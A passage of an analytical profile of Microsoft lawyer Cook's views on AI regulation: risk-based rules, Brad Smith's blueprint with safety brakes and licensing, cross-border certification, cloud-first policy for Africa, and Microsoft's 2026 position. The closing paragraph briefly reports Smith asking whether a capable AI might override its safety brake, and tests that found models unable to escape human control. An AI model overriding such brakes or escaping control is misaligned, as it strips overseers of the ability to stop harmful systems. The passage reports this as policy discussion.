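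He gave at least three other interviews that touch on the subject. When Technology Record asked in autumn 2023 how regulation would develop, he pointed to Smith's report from that May. In 2024 NCAPEC, which he chairs, asked him what APEC could do for new technology. The third is Salemme's *Cook: "We are big supporters of the AI Act"*, which the magazine Iberian Lawyer published around the start of 2024. Cook told Salemme that he divided his time between broad policy issues and more traditional legal work, which is the clearest evidence that policy is a regular part of his job. Salemme also wrote that Cook had "obviously" been involved in the legal side of the copyright promise, but that sounds more like an assumption than a reported fact.

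### Risks and results

Cook told Business Monthly that regulation should be "risk-based", with most of the resources and safeguards going to the applications that could do most harm. An AI system that helps run a city's water supply would face much stricter rules than one that summarises meetings. He supported the European Union's AI Act because it takes this approach, and he urged lawmakers to keep its list of high-risk uses clear and well defined. With such a list, companies can know in advance which rules apply to them, but a danger nobody foresaw stays off the list until lawmakers add it.

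The approach also suits Microsoft. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, the May 2023 report that Cook recommended, Smith gave employee productivity tools as an example of low-risk AI, even when a power company uses them. Microsoft sells Copilot as a productivity tool. The classification is sensible for most office work, but it would put much of what Microsoft sells under the lightest rules.

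Cook also wanted regulation to be "outcomes-focused", setting out what companies must achieve and letting them choose the method. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, a rule about outcomes might forbid the software to turn down women more often than men with the same finances, whereas a rule about methods would tell the bank which test to run. A rule about outcomes stays useful when the technology changes. But somebody has to measure the outcome, and the bank will already have refused the loans by the time anyone can detect discrimination in the figures.

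That delay matters more for frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. Cook named them as a particular source of risk but didn't explain what they might do. Smith wrote in the blueprint that their abilities were hard to predict, and that Microsoft had sometimes discovered a model's limits only after releasing it to some users. He also warned that some people would use such models as weapons, and that anyone with a model's files could easily move them to another country.

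Smith therefore wanted developers to notify a regulator before large training runs, assess the dangers and test each model before release. These requirements concern method, so they fit badly with a general preference for rules about outcomes. Cook did not explain how to reconcile the two.

### The five-point plan

Cook offered Egyptian readers a five-point plan for governing AI. Its headings come word for word from Smith's blueprint, and Cook added little detail.

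The first point is to build on safety frameworks that governments have already produced. Smith mainly meant the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It would stay voluntary, but he proposed that the US government buy AI for important decisions only from suppliers who attested that they followed it.

The next proposal is for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, water systems and traffic. Smith compared them to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854 by cutting the cable. Governments would decide which systems needed a brake, developers would build it in, and operators would test it regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres, so that the centre's operator could step in if the application's own brake failed.

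The third point, a legal framework "based on the technology architecture for AI", contains the most far-reaching proposals. Smith divided AI into applications, models and data centres, and wanted different rules for each. Existing law would cover most applications. For example, a bank may not discriminate in mortgage lending, whether or not it uses AI. The most powerful models and the data centres that ran them would need licences from a new regulator.

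The last two points are less contentious. To make AI more transparent, Smith proposed a public register of high-risk systems and labels on some AI-generated content. He also wanted academic researchers to have access to more computing power, and he called for governments and companies to work together on using AI to protect democracy, teach skills and support sustainability.

Cook's summary did not mention licences or a new regulator. A reader in Cairo could not have guessed from his third heading that Microsoft wanted governments to decide who may develop the most powerful models. In the same interview he recommended Microsoft's *AI in Africa*, which contains the licensing proposals, so he was not hiding them. But they are the part of the plan that most needs debate, because licences could keep dangerous models off the market while also protecting Microsoft and its partner OpenAI from smaller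 competitors that could not afford to comply. Smith anticipated some of this criticism when he wrote that a licensed data centre need not belong to a large cloud company such as Microsoft.

The plan Cook presented was a standard Microsoft text. The company also published versions for the United Kingdom and Japan, and said in an article on the South African site IT-Online that it had "reworked" the blueprint for different countries and regions.

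### One safety certificate for many countries

Cook told Business Monthly that an AI system certified as safe in one country should also qualify as safe in another. He compared this to aviation, where common standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization mean that nobody has to refit an aeroplane in mid-flight between Cairo and Cape Town. Smith had used the same comparison nine months earlier in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), with a flight from Brussels to New York. Cook's remark that AI governance is "a journey, not a destination" also comes from Smith's article.

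The arrangement would save Microsoft money, because it sells the same AI services in many countries and could avoid repeating the tests in each. Smaller companies might gain even more, since a start-up in Nairobi could perhaps afford one certification but not twenty. Governments with few AI specialists could rely on tests done elsewhere instead of building their own laboratories.

The comparison with aviation has limits, though. Countries can accept one another's aircraft certificates because they have agreed on minimum standards, and AI had no equivalent when Cook spoke. Without such standards, companies could seek approval in whichever country had the weakest requirements. An aeroplane also flies much the same over Egypt as over South Africa, while a medical chatbot that works well in English may give dangerous advice in Amharic. Smith himself wrote in the blueprint that AI's effects vary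 with the setting, and that developers can often identify them only in a particular application.

In his interview, Cook wanted rules that matched internationally, but he also said that each country should take account of its own values and aspirations. A reasonable compromise would be for countries to share certificates for the underlying models and keep their own checks on how people use them.

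Cook made a similar case for the Asia-Pacific region in his NCAPEC interview. He said that consistent standards for privacy and cybersecurity would make it easier to develop AI and offer it across borders. A company that trains fraud-detection software on payments from several countries, for example, may have to follow a different privacy law in each. He also hoped that APEC would help its 21 members build skills and infrastructure, and that open trade would give AI start-ups larger markets. But APEC works by voluntary agreement, so it can only encourage its members to align their laws.

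### Africa's part, and the case for the cloud

Cook says emerging economies should help write the rules for AI. "AI governance should not be left to certain countries alone", he told Business Monthly, and he wanted African countries to join the international talks. He argued, mostly on practical grounds, that if rules differ too much from place to place, they create barriers and some countries miss the benefits of AI. He did not discuss what African governments might want that richer ones would not, or what they should do if the others outvoted them.

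The aviation comparison and the five points came from Smith. Cook probably came closest to an emphasis of his own in the Egyptian and APEC interviews, when he applied the company's ideas to regions outside the United States and Europe, where he had spent most of his career. The interviewers' choice of subject may partly explain this.

He was more specific about domestic policy, saying these countries should write national AI strategies, invest in broadband, teach digital skills and adopt "cloud-first" policies. Such policies generally direct public bodies to consider cloud services before buying their own machines. Cook called the public cloud the critical infrastructure behind AI and said governments should remove obstacles to using it. Lillian Barnard, the president of Microsoft Africa, had made the same recommendation two months earlier in Microsoft's *Governing AI in Africa* (2024).

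There is a good argument for it. Few governments or companies can afford the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run large AI models, and renting lets the others pay only for what they use. Akua Gyekye, who handles government affairs for Microsoft in Africa, put the continent's share of the world's computing power at 1% or 2% in TechCabal's *Microsoft says AI could add $136 billion to Africa* (2026). Renting could let a hospital in Accra use AI to read X-rays without waiting for a national supercomputer.

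But this recommendation would benefit Cook's employer more directly than any of his others. Microsoft is one of the world's largest sellers of cloud services, and Cook led the lawyers who supported those sales. Some of the "roadblocks" he wanted governments to remove may also exist for good reasons. For example, a law that keeps health records inside the country makes foreign cloud services harder to use but also keeps the records under the control of local courts.

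African governments have repeatedly asked cloud companies to build data centres in their countries, as TechCabal reported, and Microsoft has done so in South Africa. Barnard listed data centres in Cape Town and Johannesburg but in no other African city, so a ministry elsewhere on the continent that followed Cook's advice and chose Microsoft would probably have stored its data abroad. A government that took the advice could still protect itself by making suppliers compete, insisting on the right to move its data to another company, and keeping the most sensitive records at home, but Cook did not mention such conditions.

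### Microsoft's position in 2026

In October 2026 Smith called for global safety rules for AI and complained that washing machines and cartons of milk faced stricter ones. Constantin (2026), in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC*, described three measures that he wanted:

- an emergency brake on AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, both at the company running the model and in the cloud underneath it
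- a legal duty to report incidents, so that people learn when an AI agent has broken into their systems
- checks by government evaluators before companies release frontier models, which he considered the most important of the three

Smith thought Britain should lead because its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models. He called voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. Two days after the BBC released the interview, he said that industry and governments must "act with urgency", according to Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026).

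This looks like a large change from Cook's interviews. He had spoken warmly of the voluntary commitments that Microsoft made at the White House in July 2023, and had not asked for government approval of new models. The change from Smith's blueprint is much smaller. Smith had already proposed brakes in both the application and the data centre, and licences that depended on testing before release. He had also written that society should not rely on developers' self-restraint alone. The new elements are the duty to inform victims, the choice of Britain as leader, and the extension of the brake to autonomous devices.

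Microsoft's commercial reason for wanting rules has also become clearer. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and it later pressed OpenAI to delay another. Smith agreed that the government was right to act on the danger from one of Anthropic's models but objected to its method. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said, according to The Next Web's *Brad Smith: the US regulates AI with no clear rules* (2026). Published rules would protect the public better than sudden orders, and they would also let Microsoft promise its customers that a model will still be available next month.

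It is unknown whether Cook agrees with the firmer line, as a web search found no statement by him on AI governance from 2025 or 2026. He also did not discuss catastrophic risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) in his interviews with Technology Record, Business Monthly and NCAPEC. Smith raised a related question in 2023, asking whether a more capable AI system might override its safety brake. He answered that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Claude and found them unable to escape human control, but that such testing would have to continue. Cook recommended the report in which Smith wrote this, but that is too little evidence to attribute a view to him.
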